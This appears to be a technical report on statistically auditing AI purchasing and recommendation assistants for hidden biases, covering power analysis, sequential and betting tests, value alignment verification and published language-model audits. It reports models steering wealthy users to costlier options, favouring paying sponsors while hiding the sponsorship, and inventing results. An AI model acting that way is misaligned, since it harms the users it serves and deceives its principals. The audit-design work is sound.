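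An auditor who counts disagreements over 5,400 noisy decisions has only a 6% chance of rejecting the biased assistant, barely more than the chance of rejecting an aligned one. A pass would therefore be almost no evidence of alignment, even though a better statistic would detect the bias 95% of the time with the same number of decisions. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), which studies audits of language models' internal representations, recommends treating every audit as a power analysis and reporting a null result as underpowered when the bias was too small for the audit to detect.

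### Searching in many directions

The signed statistic requires the auditor to suspect a particular supplier. If the bias could be for or against that supplier, the count rises from 5,400 to about 6,500. If the auditor has 100 suspicions, such as a preference for a certain brand, a certain colour or the offer at the top of the page, the usual method is to test each one and divide the 5% allowance equally among the tests. Each test then has a size of 0.05%, so the auditor rejects only if the total is at least 3.29 standard deviations from zero, instead of 1.645. The count rises to about 12,200, assuming that each purchase is equally informative about every suspicion.

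A hundredfold increase in suspicions therefore multiplies the number of decisions needed by about 2.3, and 10,000 suspicions would take about 18,400 decisions. The number grows so slowly because extreme scores are rare. According to *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, the largest of m scores that contain only noise tends to be near √(2 × ln m), which is 3.0 for 100 scores and only 4.3 for 10,000. *Hypothesis testing for high-dimensional sparse binary regression* (2013) finds the same dependence on the logarithm for yes-or-no outcomes like the assistant's.

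Looking only at the largest score works well if the assistant has one bias or very few. If it has a moderate number of weaker biases, none may stand out. The higher criticism test checks whether too many of the scores are fairly large. Both papers find that it can detect biases in this middle range that the largest score misses.

*Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests* (Janssen, 2000) proves that any test that leaves the form of the alternative open has high power in only a limited set of directions of departure from the hypothesis, and that the choice of test fixes those directions in advance. Many people use Pearson's chi-squared test as an all-purpose check, but *On the statistical analysis of grouped data* (2024) identifies departures that the test detects no more often than it rejects a true hypothesis, even as the data grow without limit. An auditor who names no suspected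 bias therefore still decides, by choosing a test, which biases the audit will tend to miss.

The logarithmic growth also requires every purchase to test all the suspicions at once. If the assistant deviates in only one of M situations, and each decision tests only one situation, the auditor has to check all of them. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, prove that the count is then at least of order M ÷ KL, and the usual method of scanning for the largest score adds a factor of about ln M. With 100 product categories and a bias of 0.02 in one of them, the auditor would need about 12,200 decisions in each category, or 1.2 million in all.

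### Detection and harm

A bias that is harder to detect also does less damage. The bias adds the same welfare loss, W = b²/4 per decision, to noisy choices as to exact ones, whether the noise reflects passing changes in what the principal wants or plain mistakes. The two sampling laws can therefore be written in terms of harm:

exact choices: n ≈ 3 ÷ √W

noisy choices: n ≈ 0.54 ÷ W.

Multiplying n by W gives the principal's total loss over an audit of that length. In the table, one unit of value is again $100.

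| Bias b | Loss per purchase | Total loss, exact choices | Total loss, noisy choices and signed sum | Total loss, noisy choices and disagreement count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 4 cents | $6 | $54 | $22,000 |
| 0.02 | 1 cent | $3 | $54 | $88,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 cents | $1.50 | $54 | $350,000 |

With exact choices, the total loss before detection shrinks in proportion to the bias. With noisy choices and the best statistic, the total loss is the same whatever the size of the bias, because the evidence and the harm per decision are both proportional to b². A small enough bias takes a very long time to detect, but the principal will have lost no more by then than with a larger one. The loss does depend on the noise, and halving the noise scale would halve the $54. With a poor statistic such as the disagreement count, the principal loses more before detecting a smaller bias, because the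 evidence per decision shrinks faster than the harm.

The $54 loss is the total for the whole audit, however many principals contribute to it. If 10,000 offices use the same biased assistant and each audits it alone, together they lose $540,000 before their audits are long enough to detect the bias. If one auditor can combine their records and knows each office's preferences, the audit needs less than one purchase per office, and the offices lose $54 in total.

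### The flat-maximum argument

Long before anyone audited an AI, economists argued about how to assess deviations that barely reduce payoffs. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. People in experiments persistently bid more than the theory predicts for someone who cares only about average winnings. *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions* (Harrison, 1989) argues that experimenters should have measured these deviations in expected payoffs rather than in bids. Near the best bid, the payoff curve is almost flat, so a noticeably different bid may cost the bidder almost nothing. Harrison concluded that the evidence was too weak to reject the theory.

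An auction with four bidders shows how flat the curve can be. Suppose each bidder's value for the item is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10, and three of them bid three-quarters of their value, as the theory predicts. If the fourth values the item at $5, their best bid is $3.75, which gives an expected profit of 15.6 cents. Bidding $4 lowers that to 15.2 cents. Bidding 25 cents too much therefore costs less than half a cent, for the same reason that a $2 bias costs the office one cent per purchase.

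Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, made this a general objection to significance tests. Nobody optimises exactly, so with enough data a test will reject anyone, and the test statistic will not show whether the person was nearly optimal. Varian proposed measuring how much less the chooser could have spent and been just as well off. For the principal who wants to spend half the budget on pens, a delegate that spends 51% on them wastes 0.02% of the budget by this measure, and one that spends 60% wastes 2%. Varian suggested 5% waste as a reasonable threshold, which a delegate could stay under while spending 65% of the budget on pens.

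Cochrane (1989), in *The Sensitivity of Tests of the Intertemporal Allocation of Consumption*, found the same flatness in saving and spending. According to the standard theory, people spread their spending over time based on their expected long-run income. Cochrane calculated how much they would lose by instead spending whatever they earned each period. In the settings that popular tests assumed, the loss was typically less than 10 cents to $1 per quarter, so those tests could reject the theory over behaviour that hardly mattered to anyone. He proposed treating the range of behaviour with trivial costs as "economic standard errors" around a model's predictions.

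An auditor can decide in advance how large a loss would matter. If the office doesn't mind losing up to 25 cents per purchase, the smallest bias worth finding is 0.1, and about 230 noisy decisions are enough to detect it. With a much longer record, the auditor should test whether the bias exceeds 0.1 rather than whether it is zero. Otherwise, the audit will eventually reject assistants whose bias is too small to matter.

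### Replies to the argument

In *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, Cox, Smith and Walker (1992) defended the experiments that Harrison had criticised, objecting in part that a loss of utility has no natural scale. Expected utility theory ranks gambles, and multiplying all the utilities by a thousand leaves the ranking unchanged, so the theory doesn't define what makes a loss small. This matters less for the purchasing assistant, whose mistakes cost the principal a definite number of dollars, than for a delegate that decides whom to interview or which patients to see first. For that kind of delegate, somebody has to choose the units of W before anyone can call it small.

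Cox and colleagues' second objection is that Harrison reported the median loss. A median bid rarely wins an auction, so changing it rarely affects anyone's profit. They quote Daniel Friedman's remark that the procedure "can hide many large losses under more numerous small losses". According to Friedman, it would not reveal a problem even if four or more bidders chose their bids at random. In the four-bidder example, someone who values the item at $9 and overbids by the same proportion as before, offering $7.20 instead of $6.75, loses nearly 5 cents, ten times as much as the person who values it at $5.

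In one series of experiments, participants earned an average of $22.48 per experiment, less than half the $48.42 they would have earned by bidding as the theory predicts. The difference is much larger than you would expect from a flat payoff curve, probably because it compares everyone bidding less with everyone bidding more. A person who overbids loses little if the others' bids stay the same, but when everyone overbids, the winner makes less profit every time.

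Cox and colleagues also had experimental evidence. If people overbid because the stakes are too small to think about, raising the stakes should lower their bids. Experiments that multiplied the payoffs by three, and later by as much as 20, produced no significant change, though bids rose slightly at the higher multiples. An auditor could likewise raise the stakes for a delegate. If its errors disappear, they were probably carelessness. If it keeps favouring the same supplier by the same proportion, the errors look more like a preference.

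### When a small bias can still do harm

The formula W = b²/4 does not cover the earlier assistant that takes the worse option in a random 1% of decisions. With exact choices, an auditor detects that assistant in the same 299 decisions, but by then the principal has lost about $150 instead of $3. Halving the error rate halves the loss per decision but doubles the number of decisions needed to detect the assistant, so the total loss stays at about $150.

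Uneven stakes are the most serious problem. Suppose one purchase in 100 is for equipment that costs 1,000 times as much as the other purchases, and the assistant's bonus for the favoured supplier grows in proportion to the price. The disagreement rate is still 1%, so with exact choices the auditor still needs 299 decisions. But the average loss per purchase rises from 1 cent to 11 cents, and the loss over the audit rises from $3 to $33. The typical mistake looks as harmless as before because 99 out of 100 mistakes involve small purchases. If the assistant were biased only on equipment, the auditor would need 100 times as many ordinary decisions to catch it, because the divergence would be confined to rare contexts.

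Real records can be just as lopsided. *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests* (Varian, 1990) examined the weekly purchases of 38 hospital patients who spent earned tokens on things like cigarettes, candy and milk. Of 266 weekly choices, 252 were fully efficient, 12 wasted less than 8% of the week's budget, one wasted 9% and one wasted 19%. If all the weekly budgets count equally, that last choice accounts for 29% of all the waste in the experiment. Varian accurately reports that 98% of the choices were at least 95% efficient, but someone responsible for the patients' money would also want to know about the 19% loss.

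Auditors can reduce this problem by weighting each decision by its stakes, or by auditing large purchases separately. Either approach makes the test better at finding expensive errors and worse at finding cheap ones. It also reduces the effective number of decisions, because the weighted total depends mostly on a few large purchases.

A bias can also matter to people other than the principal. George Akerlof and Janet Yellen showed in 1985 that small departures from optimal behaviour, which cost each person very little, can have much larger effects on a market. A bias of 0.02 costs the office one cent per purchase, but it moves 1% of purchases from the competitor to the favoured supplier. Halving the bias cuts the office's loss by three quarters but the competitor's lost sales by only half. The office may reasonably decide that finding the bias isn't worth observing 5,400 decisions, though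 a competitor, or a regulator responsible for thousands of offices that use the same assistant, could reasonably disagree.

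## Choosing the questions and when to stop

The counts of 299 and 5,400 decisions are for an auditor who takes whatever menus an ordinary purchasing job produces and fixes the length of the record in advance. An auditor of an AI system can often do better by writing the menus and checking the evidence as each decision arrives.

### One well-placed question

With exact choices, the auditor needs 299 ordinary decisions because the assistant goes wrong on only 1% of ordinary menus. If the auditor writes a menu that falls in that 1%, one decision is enough. Suppose both suppliers sell the same box of printer paper, the principal doesn't care which company it comes from, and the competitor charges $1.99 less. With one unit of value worth $100, v is −0.0199. An aligned assistant buys from the competitor, but one with a bias of 0.02 or more adds at least $2 to the value of the favoured supplier's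 offer and buys there instead.

A few more questions measure the bias. The auditor starts with a large discount from the competitor and halves the possible range each time. For an assistant with a bias of $2, the search goes like this:

| Competitor's discount | Assistant buys from | Range left for the bias |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | Competitor | $0 to $50 |
| $25 | Competitor | $0 to $25 |
| $12.50 | Competitor | $0 to $12.50 |
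| $6.25 | Competitor | $0 to $6.25 |
| $3.13 | Competitor | $0 to $3.13 |
| $1.56 | Favoured supplier | $1.56 to $3.13 |

Six answers narrow the range from $100 to less than $2, and one more question would halve it again. By contrast, detecting a bias half as large from ordinary decisions takes twice as many decisions.

The auditor must know v for each menu she writes. This is easy when the two products are identical and much harder when they differ in quality or delivery time, because she then has to know the principal's indifference point to within $2. Each question also tests only one suspicion, so an auditor who suspects 100 different biases may need 100 questions. But if the assistant treats a test menu as it would a real one, the test purchases need not be real, and the principal loses nothing during the test.

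### Noisy answers

When choices are noisy, the auditor can offer the same paper at the same price from both suppliers. An aligned assistant takes the favoured supplier's offer half the time, and an assistant with a bias of 0.02 takes it 55% of the time. This menu provides five times as much evidence as the average ordinary menu, so the auditor needs about 1,080 decisions instead of 5,400. In 1,080 decisions, the aligned assistant would pick the favoured supplier about 540 times and the biased assistant would pick it about 594 times. The auditor rejects the assistant if the count is above 567.

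This saving is a constant factor, so halving the bias still quadruples the count, to about 4,300. Lowering the noise helps more near indifference than with ordinary menus, because the count near indifference is proportional to the square of the noise scale. Halving the noise cuts that count from 1,080 decisions to 270, while the count for ordinary menus falls only from 5,400 to 2,700.

Noise harms the halving search more, because one wrong answer sends the auditor into the wrong half of the range. An error on the first question is unlikely, since an assistant with a $2 bias would pay $50 extra less than 1% of the time. Errors are more likely on the last few questions, and telling a bias of $1.56 from one of $3.13 would take well over 1,000 repetitions.

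Equal offers also make choices most susceptible to the order effects that Buchanan and Foster found in models close to indifference, so the auditor should list each supplier first in half of the menus.

### Choosing prices to learn values

Balcan and colleagues worked out how much it helps an auditor to choose the questions when learning a buyer's whole utility function. For linear utility, where each unit of a good has a fixed value, their method is again a halving search. To compare pens with notebooks, the auditor makes every other good too expensive to buy and sets the budget so low that the buyer spends all of it on whichever of the two they prefer at those prices. The auditor then raises the price of pens if the buyer chose pens and lowers it if they chose notebooks. The price at which the buyer switches gives the relative value of the two goods.

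In the table, ℓ is the number of goods, ε is the error rate the auditor will accept, κ is the number of steps in which the value of an extra unit falls, and k is the number of bits needed to write each value. Entries that are not exact numbers leave out constants and logarithms.

| Preferences | Random budgets | Chosen budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | ℓ/ε | kℓ |
| Separable and piecewise linear | κℓ/ε, if the steps are known | kκℓ |
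| CES | ℓ/ε, if the parameter is known | 2 |
| Leontief | A fixed number | 1 |

The chosen budgets recover the utility function exactly, and for CES they also identify the parameter. With four goods and values of 10 binary digits, the linear method takes about 40 questions for each of three comparisons, or about 120 in all. Each additional binary digit adds four questions per comparison.

Two questions are enough for CES because the buyer always buys some of every good, so each answer gives a quantity for every good instead of a single yes or no. The auditor first sets all prices equal, then to 1, 2, 3 and so on. The change in quantities shows how readily the buyer substitutes one good for another, and the quantities then give the values. These results assume exact choices. Gauthier and colleagues also note that adaptive sampling can increase a test's power.

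Choosing questions saves so much only when the answer to one question settles many others. For example, an assistant that buys from the favoured supplier when the competitor is $5 cheaper will also do so when the competitor is $4 cheaper, so there is no need to ask about the $4 case. If an assistant could go wrong on any single menu while behaving perfectly on all the rest, we could not use its answer on one menu to predict its answer on another.

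Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, make this precise for audits of whether a model treats groups of people differently. Their measure, the intergroup star number, is roughly the number of comparisons between groups that the models under consideration could change one at a time. They prove that the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε until it reaches the star number. The auditor can therefore stop early if the star number is small, as it is when one threshold governs all the choices. If it is very large, even an auditor who chooses every question needs twice as many queries each time the divergence halves. With some extra queries, their method also works when the model's owner falsifies answers, as long as the chance of a false answer is below one half.

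### A driving test for values

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) set out to design a short set of questions, like a driving test, that an auditor could give to any delegate. They call a delegate ε-value aligned if, from every possible situation, its behaviour earns the principal at most ε less than the best possible behaviour would. Exact alignment means ε is zero.

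They assume that principal and delegate both score outcomes by adding up weighted features, such as price and quality. The delegate's weights need not equal the principal's, since many sets of weights lead to the same choices. They only have to lie in the set of weights under which everything the delegate might choose is also best for the principal. Brown and colleagues describe a region inside that set, the aligned reward polytope, with one inequality for each situation, each right action and each wrong action:

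delegate's weights × (features expected after the right action − features expected after the wrong action) > 0.

The inequality has to be strict, because a delegate that scores every outcome zero would satisfy a version with "≥" and could do anything.

Most of these inequalities follow from a few others. In the purchasing example, suppose that v is always a whole number of dollars and that the delegate scores A above B by w₁ × v + w₂, where w₂ is its bonus for the favoured supplier. When A is $1 better, the right choice requires w₁ + w₂ > 0. When B is $1 better, it requires w₁ − w₂ > 0. A delegate that meets both conditions chooses correctly on every other menu, so the test needs only these two questions, the ones closest to indifference. The assistant with a $2 bias fails the question where B is $1 better.

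Brown and colleagues used linear programming to remove redundant inequalities in the same way. In one small simulated world, a robot must reach a goal on an island without entering the water. Two questions were enough to verify any robot that fits their assumptions. One checks that the robot prefers reaching the goal to crossing more land, and the other that it prefers crossing land to crossing water.

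They prove that two queries can verify ε-value alignment across infinitely many environments. In each test environment, the delegate can stay where it is or take a gamble that leads either to the principal's favourite state or to the worst one. The auditor sets the odds so that, by the principal's values, the gamble is slightly worse than staying in the first environment and slightly better in the second. A delegate that always stays in the first and always gambles in the second must value every state almost exactly as the principal does.

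The theorem assumes that the delegate is perfectly rational, that the auditor can build any environment, and that a single query reveals the delegate's policy, meaning what it would do in every state. With 1,000 states, the two queries return almost 2,000 answers. A delegate that passes is aligned to within ε, but one that fails may be aligned too, because small differences in values don't always lead to worse choices.

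Even so, the result shows that checking a delegate's values can take far fewer questions than learning them. With the best method Brown and colleagues cite for learning values this way, the number of questions grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, while their test always takes two. In the purchasing example, testing for a $2 bias takes one question and measuring it takes six.

An auditor usually sees only a delegate's actions. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment, because a delegate that acts at random might choose correctly every time. A purchasing assistant that tossed a coin would pass ten two-option questions about once in 1,000 attempts, and adding questions would make a lucky pass less likely but not impossible.

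They therefore tried three rules of thumb for choosing situations in which to observe an action. One selects the situations where a wrong action would harm the principal most. In simulated grid worlds, this rule produced many redundant questions, and their number grew with the size of the world even when the principal's values stayed equally simple. The other two rules select situations that distinguish between sets of values, and they required far fewer questions. High-stakes questions are still useful, but a slightly misaligned delegate will usually answer them correctly.

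### The driving experiment

Brown and colleagues also tested their method in a driving simulator, where nobody had written down the principal's values. An algorithm inferred them by asking which of two routes the principal preferred. It then turned the answers into a test by discarding duplicate questions, questions whose two routes differed in value by less than ε, and questions whose answers followed from other answers.

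A simulated principal with known values answered 10, 25, 50 or 100 questions, in an experiment repeated ten times. Accuracy was the share of delegates that the test classified correctly, in sets where about half were aligned. The best tests were 100% accurate, and one of these kept only six of the original 100 questions. More answers always helped, but the gains above 50 were minimal.

With real human preferences, the best accuracy was 72%, compared with about 50% for guessing. This was in a pilot study in which the researchers supplied the preferences themselves. They decided which delegates were truly aligned by watching one route from each and judging whether it looked reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified" because it ignores situations that a sensible driver rarely reaches. The 72% is also the highest accuracy across all the values of ε they tried, so accuracy on new data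 could well be lower.

Later papers discuss the problem more than they use the solution. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) repeats that exact verification would mean sampling a robot's behaviour in every possible state, which is often impossible in tasks such as driving. It evaluates its robots by measuring how far their paths stray from a human demonstrator's in environments new to them. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats every finite behavioural test as evidence only about the situations it covers. A language model faces far more varied situations than an agent in a grid world, and nobody has a short list of features that both the model and its principal are known to use.

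### Why repeated checking causes false alarms

An auditor who checks the record repeatedly and stops as soon as it looks bad will reject more aligned assistants than one who checks only at the end. Suppose the auditor plans the 5,400-decision test but checks the running total along the way, and rejects the assistant whenever the total is more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average for an aligned assistant. A single check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With two evenly spaced checks, the chance is 8%, and with ten it is about 17%. If the auditor checks after every decision, about half of all aligned assistants fail by the end of the test.

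The running total drifts up and down by chance, and an auditor who keeps checking it ends up judging the delegate by the worst value the total reaches. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) cite the extreme case, in which someone who watches an ordinary p-value continuously, with no limit on the amount of data, is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

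### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald published a solution in 1945. The auditor keeps the same running total of evidence as in the fixed-length test for noisy choices. For error rates of 5%, the auditor rejects the assistant when the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, clears it when the total reaches −2.94, and otherwise asks for another decision. At the upper limit, a biased assistant is 19 times as likely as an aligned one to produce the observed record.

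A biased assistant's total rises by 0.001 per ordinary decision on average. It ends at the upper limit 95% of the time and at the lower limit 5% of the time, so

average number of decisions = (0.95 × 2.94 − 0.05 × 2.94) ÷ 0.001 ≈ 2,650.

The same average applies to an aligned assistant. Wald's test therefore takes about half as many decisions on average as the fixed test, with the same error rates, because the auditor can stop early when the evidence is clear. Some audits take longer, and about 9% would still be running after 5,400 decisions. If the true bias is 0.01, halfway between the two hypotheses, the total does not tend to rise or fall, and the test takes about 4,300 decisions on average.

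When choices are exact, a biased assistant first disagrees after 95 decisions on average, but an aligned one still has to complete all 299.

### Betting against the assistant

Wald's test requires the auditor to name one size of bias in advance and to follow the stopping rule. Statisticians have since developed anytime-valid tests, most of which work like a series of bets. These tests limit the chance of a false alarm no matter when or why the auditor stops.

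The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on each of the assistant's choices, at odds that would be fair if the assistant were aligned. When both suppliers make the same offer, the auditor might multiply the money by 1.10 if the assistant picks the favoured supplier and by 0.90 if it picks the competitor. The bet breaks even on average if the assistant is aligned and picks each supplier half the time, but the money tends to grow if the assistant picks the favoured supplier 55% of the time.

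The amount of money is called an e-value. If the assistant is aligned, the e-value averages at most $1, no matter when the auditor stops. An inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939 implies that a bettor who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The auditor can therefore check the money after every decision, reject the assistant if the amount reaches $20, and still have a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

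The table compares the three methods for a bias of 0.02. The last row gives the average for a biased assistant, because an aligned one usually never reaches $20.

| Method | Ordinary menus | Equal offers only |
|---|---|---|
| One check at a fixed length | 5,400 | 1,080 |
| Wald's test, on average | 2,650 | 530 |
| Betting until the money reaches $20, on average | 3,000 | 600 |

Being free to stop at any time lowers the bettor's detection rate. After 5,400 ordinary decisions, the bettor would have caught about 87% of biased assistants, compared with 95% for an auditor who checked only once, at the end. But the bettor can keep going and will eventually catch almost all of them, while the auditor with a fixed test can't simply add more data after a disappointing result.

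An auditor who bets as if the bias were twice its true size makes no progress on average, because the losses cancel the gains. If the auditor bets as if it were half its true size, the evidence still grows three quarters as fast as it would with the best bets. When the size of the bias is unknown, it is therefore safer to bet too little than too much, or to adjust the bets using earlier decisions. The auditor can also use earlier decisions to choose the next menu. The guarantee still holds in both cases, as long as the auditor places each bet before seeing the choice.

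### Detecting a change in a model's behaviour

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, used this approach to check whether a model still behaves as it did when a company or regulator approved it. The auditor sends the same prompts to the old and new versions and scores each answer between 0 and 1 for some behaviour, such as toxicity. A small neural network, trained on earlier answers, decides how to bet. After each pair of answers, the auditor multiplies the money by

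[1 + φ(old model's score) − φ(new model's score)] ÷ exp(ε).

Here φ is the network's output, which is higher for scores that look typical of the old model. If the two versions behave alike, the φ terms cancel on average. Dividing by exp(ε) shrinks the money a little each time, so a change smaller than the tolerance ε doesn't produce a steady profit. The auditor rejects when the money reaches $20.

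For the toxicity experiment, Richter and colleagues gradually removed the safety training from three open models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. With the tolerance set to zero, the test detected the least altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts for larger changes. When they compared each original model with itself, the false-positive rate stayed below 5%. In a translation experiment, the test distinguished Llama 3 from a much better translator in nearly every run after 100 prompts.

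Richter and colleagues also tested whether training Llama 3 on unrelated tasks had made it more toxic. They set the tolerance ε to the difference produced by changing only the model's sampling settings. All five retrained versions exceeded it, and the test detected each of them every time with up to 4,000 prompts. As expected, raising ε toward the true size of a change reduced the detection rate.

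An auditor could use the same test for alignment by comparing the assistant with the principal instead of the old model. Suppose the principal and an assistant with a bias of 0.02 answer the same ordinary menus with equal noise, and each answer scores 1 for the favoured supplier and 0 for the competitor. Even if the network placed the best bets from the start, reaching $20 would take about 6,000 menus on average. Hundreds of prompts were enough in the published experiments because most of the changes were much larger. The test also needs a way to score the behaviour, and Richter and colleagues warn that it can miss changes confined to a few special prompts.

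### Choosing and stopping together

Several groups have since used related tests on AI systems. *E-valuator* (2025) adds such a test to automatic graders that score each step of an agent's work, to control how often the graders raise false alarms. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) uses e-values to audit companies that sell access to language models, and *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) covers audits that follow several streams of data at once.

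Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, combine continuous checking with chosen questions to estimate a model's average score on a fixed set of questions. They use a confidence sequence, a range for the true average that the auditor updates after each answer. With 95% probability, the range contains the true average after every answer, whereas an ordinary confidence interval guarantees this only for a sample size fixed beforehand. An auditor can also use the range to conclude that a delegate's bias is acceptable. If the principal can tolerate a bias of 0.1, the auditor can stop as soon as the whole range lies below 0.1.

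Hsu and Shekhar used earlier models' records to predict which questions would have the most informative answers. To their surprise, choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better. To estimate an average, the auditor has to give extra weight to questions it rarely asks. If it asks one question a tenth as often as the others, each answer to that question counts ten times as much, and one unusual answer can move the estimate a long way. The auditor therefore has to bet cautiously, so the range shrinks slowly. Poor predictions slow it further. An auditor who only wants to know whether a particular bias exists can ask only questions that test for it, but one who wants the disagreement rate or welfare loss over the assistant's whole job should keep asking about ordinary purchases too.

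Zhou and colleagues let the auditor change the search after every answer. The auditor looks for any group of cases, making up at least 5% of the total, in which a system's accuracy falls below a set threshold. In one experiment, they lowered a simulated system's accuracy on chemistry questions. An auditor who knew where to look could detect the problem in 15 to 25 observations, and some of the adaptive searches needed only about 20.

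In another experiment, the system extracted facts about patients' lives, such as their housing and substance use, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall but only 58% of the time in its worst category, and the threshold was 83%. An auditor who bet only on that category would need about 17 observations on average to reach $20. If agreement in that category had been 82%, the auditor would need about 8,600. Choosing where to look and when to stop saves a lot of data, but small failures still take far longer to detect than large ones.

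Zhou and colleagues also found that it is harder to stop early with a pass than with a failure. Wald's test can clear an assistant early because it only has to rule out one named bias, whereas an auditor searching for any failure might find one on the next question. Zhou and colleagues prove that, before a preset search budget runs out, an anytime-valid test can declare the search unsuccessful no more often than its permitted error rate. Even after the budget runs out, the value of a pass depends on how good the search was. In their experiments, auditors who followed a fixed plan often passed systems that had failures, because the plan rarely led them to the cases where the systems failed.

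## What audits of language models have detected, and with how much data

Most published audits of language models have looked for biases much larger than the purchasing assistant's $2 bonus, and many have found them, often with a few hundred trials per model. Several of these studies report enough detail to calculate the smallest bias they could have detected. The calculations again use a 5% false-positive rate and 95% power.

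### Higher prices for richer users

*Et Tu, Brute?* studied agents that steer richer users toward more expensive products. It used 32 invented users, all named Alex, who differ in their finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each attribute has two levels and the users cover every combination, so each wealthy user has a poor counterpart who is otherwise the same. The agents recommended five options from a fixed list of 200 flights, 200 health insurance plans or 200 doctoral programmes.

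Every user made 20 requests in each condition, which combined four instructions, such as "Find me a flight" or "Find the cheapest", with five background remarks. The study covered 13 models, three kinds of decision and 14 levels of access to the user's data, for a total of 325,000 trials. But a single comparison, such as one model choosing flights with one level of access, has only 320 trials for wealthy users and 320 for poor ones.

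For the main test, the researchers averaged the prices for each user, then subtracted each poor user's average from the wealthy counterpart's, which left 16 differences. If wealth had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so the test compares the observed average difference with the averages from all 65,536 ways of flipping the signs. If all 16 differences have the same sign, the p-value is about 1 in 33,000, so even 16 pairs can give strong evidence.

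Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every kind of decision for which they gave enough valid answers. The table shows the average extra cost of the flights recommended to wealthy users in three of the conditions.

| Model | Full profile available | Financial details blocked | Email subject lines only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $4 | −$2 |
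| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $17 | −$1 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | −$11 | $1 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | −$1 | $0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | $14 | $6 | −$6 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | −$2 | −$1 |

A price gap between rich and poor users is not always misalignment, since richer users may prefer better seats. It is much harder to justify when users ask for the cheapest flight. Given that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash returned flights averaging $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poor ones.

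The paper does not report standard deviations, but they can be recovered from Cohen's d, which is the gap divided by the standard deviation. For Claude Opus 4.8 choosing flights, d is 1.01, so the standard deviation is $198 ÷ 1.01 = $196. This appears to describe individual trials. If all 640 trials were independent, the smallest gap the study could reliably detect would be

3.29 × $196 × √(1/320 + 1/320) ≈ $51.

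That figure is probably too high. Much of the $196 comes from the difference between users who ask for the cheapest flight and users who ask for the most comfortable one, and the design removes this variation by giving every user the same mix of requests.

The blocked condition gives a better estimate. When the agent can't see a user's finances, any gap between the wealthy and poor groups should be due to chance, because the other four attributes are balanced. Across the 13 models, that gap was typically $7.60 (root mean square). The smallest reliably detectable gap is therefore 3.29 × $7.60, or about $25. The gaps for GPT-5-nano and Qwen3.5-2B are below this limit, so those two models could have a small bias or none. Detecting a $2 gap in average fares would take about 156 times as much data, or 100,000 trials per model, and many of those trials would need new users.

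The same method helps assess the paper's claim that hiding other attributes can make the bias worse. When the researchers hid employment details, GPT-5.5's gap for insurance rose from $122 to $171 a month. Chance alone typically produced insurance gaps of about $8, so the gap would typically differ by about $11 between two conditions by chance. The $49 rise is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5's gap for flights rose from $107 to $117 in the same comparison, which could easily be chance.

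Invalid answers can create much larger errors. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite often made up graduate programmes, and fewer than half of its trials in the main graduate comparison were valid. When it was given only email subject lines, which carried no information about wealth, its valid answers still showed a gap of almost $24,000 a year. The main comparison excluded its graduate results.

### Sponsors, labels and position

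Very few trials are enough to detect a strong bias. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the job of a flight-booking assistant and encouraged, but did not require, them to favour sponsoring airlines. The sponsor's flight cost almost twice as much as a similar one from another airline. Eighteen models recommended the sponsor's flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

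An assistant that puts the user first would never recommend the more expensive flight, so one such recommendation is enough to conclude that an assistant doesn't put the user first. At least 95% of the time, two trials would be enough to detect this in Grok 4.1 Fast, and ten would be enough in Claude 4.5 Opus.

Comparing two rates takes more data than estimating one. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and the user's apparent social status. When both rates are near 50%, two sets of 100 trials can reliably reveal only differences of about 23 percentage points or more. Some differences were larger than that, such as when Gemini 3 Pro recommended the sponsor to 74% of higher-status users and 27% of lower-status ones.

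More trials don't correct a faulty measurement. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models and two from OpenAI. In the first attempt, the model that graded the answers often reached its token limit before giving a verdict. The sponsored rate came out at 4.7%, whereas the original result for GPT-3.5 implied about 65%. Another fault gave the grader access to the assistant's private reasoning. The grader counted the word "sponsoring" there as telling the user about the sponsorship, so the rate of concealment appeared to be 3% instead of about 96%. With 1,000 trials, the standard error of such a rate is at most 1.6 percentage points, far smaller than these errors.

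In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed three models pages of eight products with randomised positions, prices, ratings and labels, and fitted a logit model to between 3,750 and 3,960 choices per AI model. A "Sponsored" label made all three models less likely to choose a product, the opposite effect from an instruction to promote a sponsor. For Claude Sonnet 4, the label lowered a 10% chance of selection to 8.9%.

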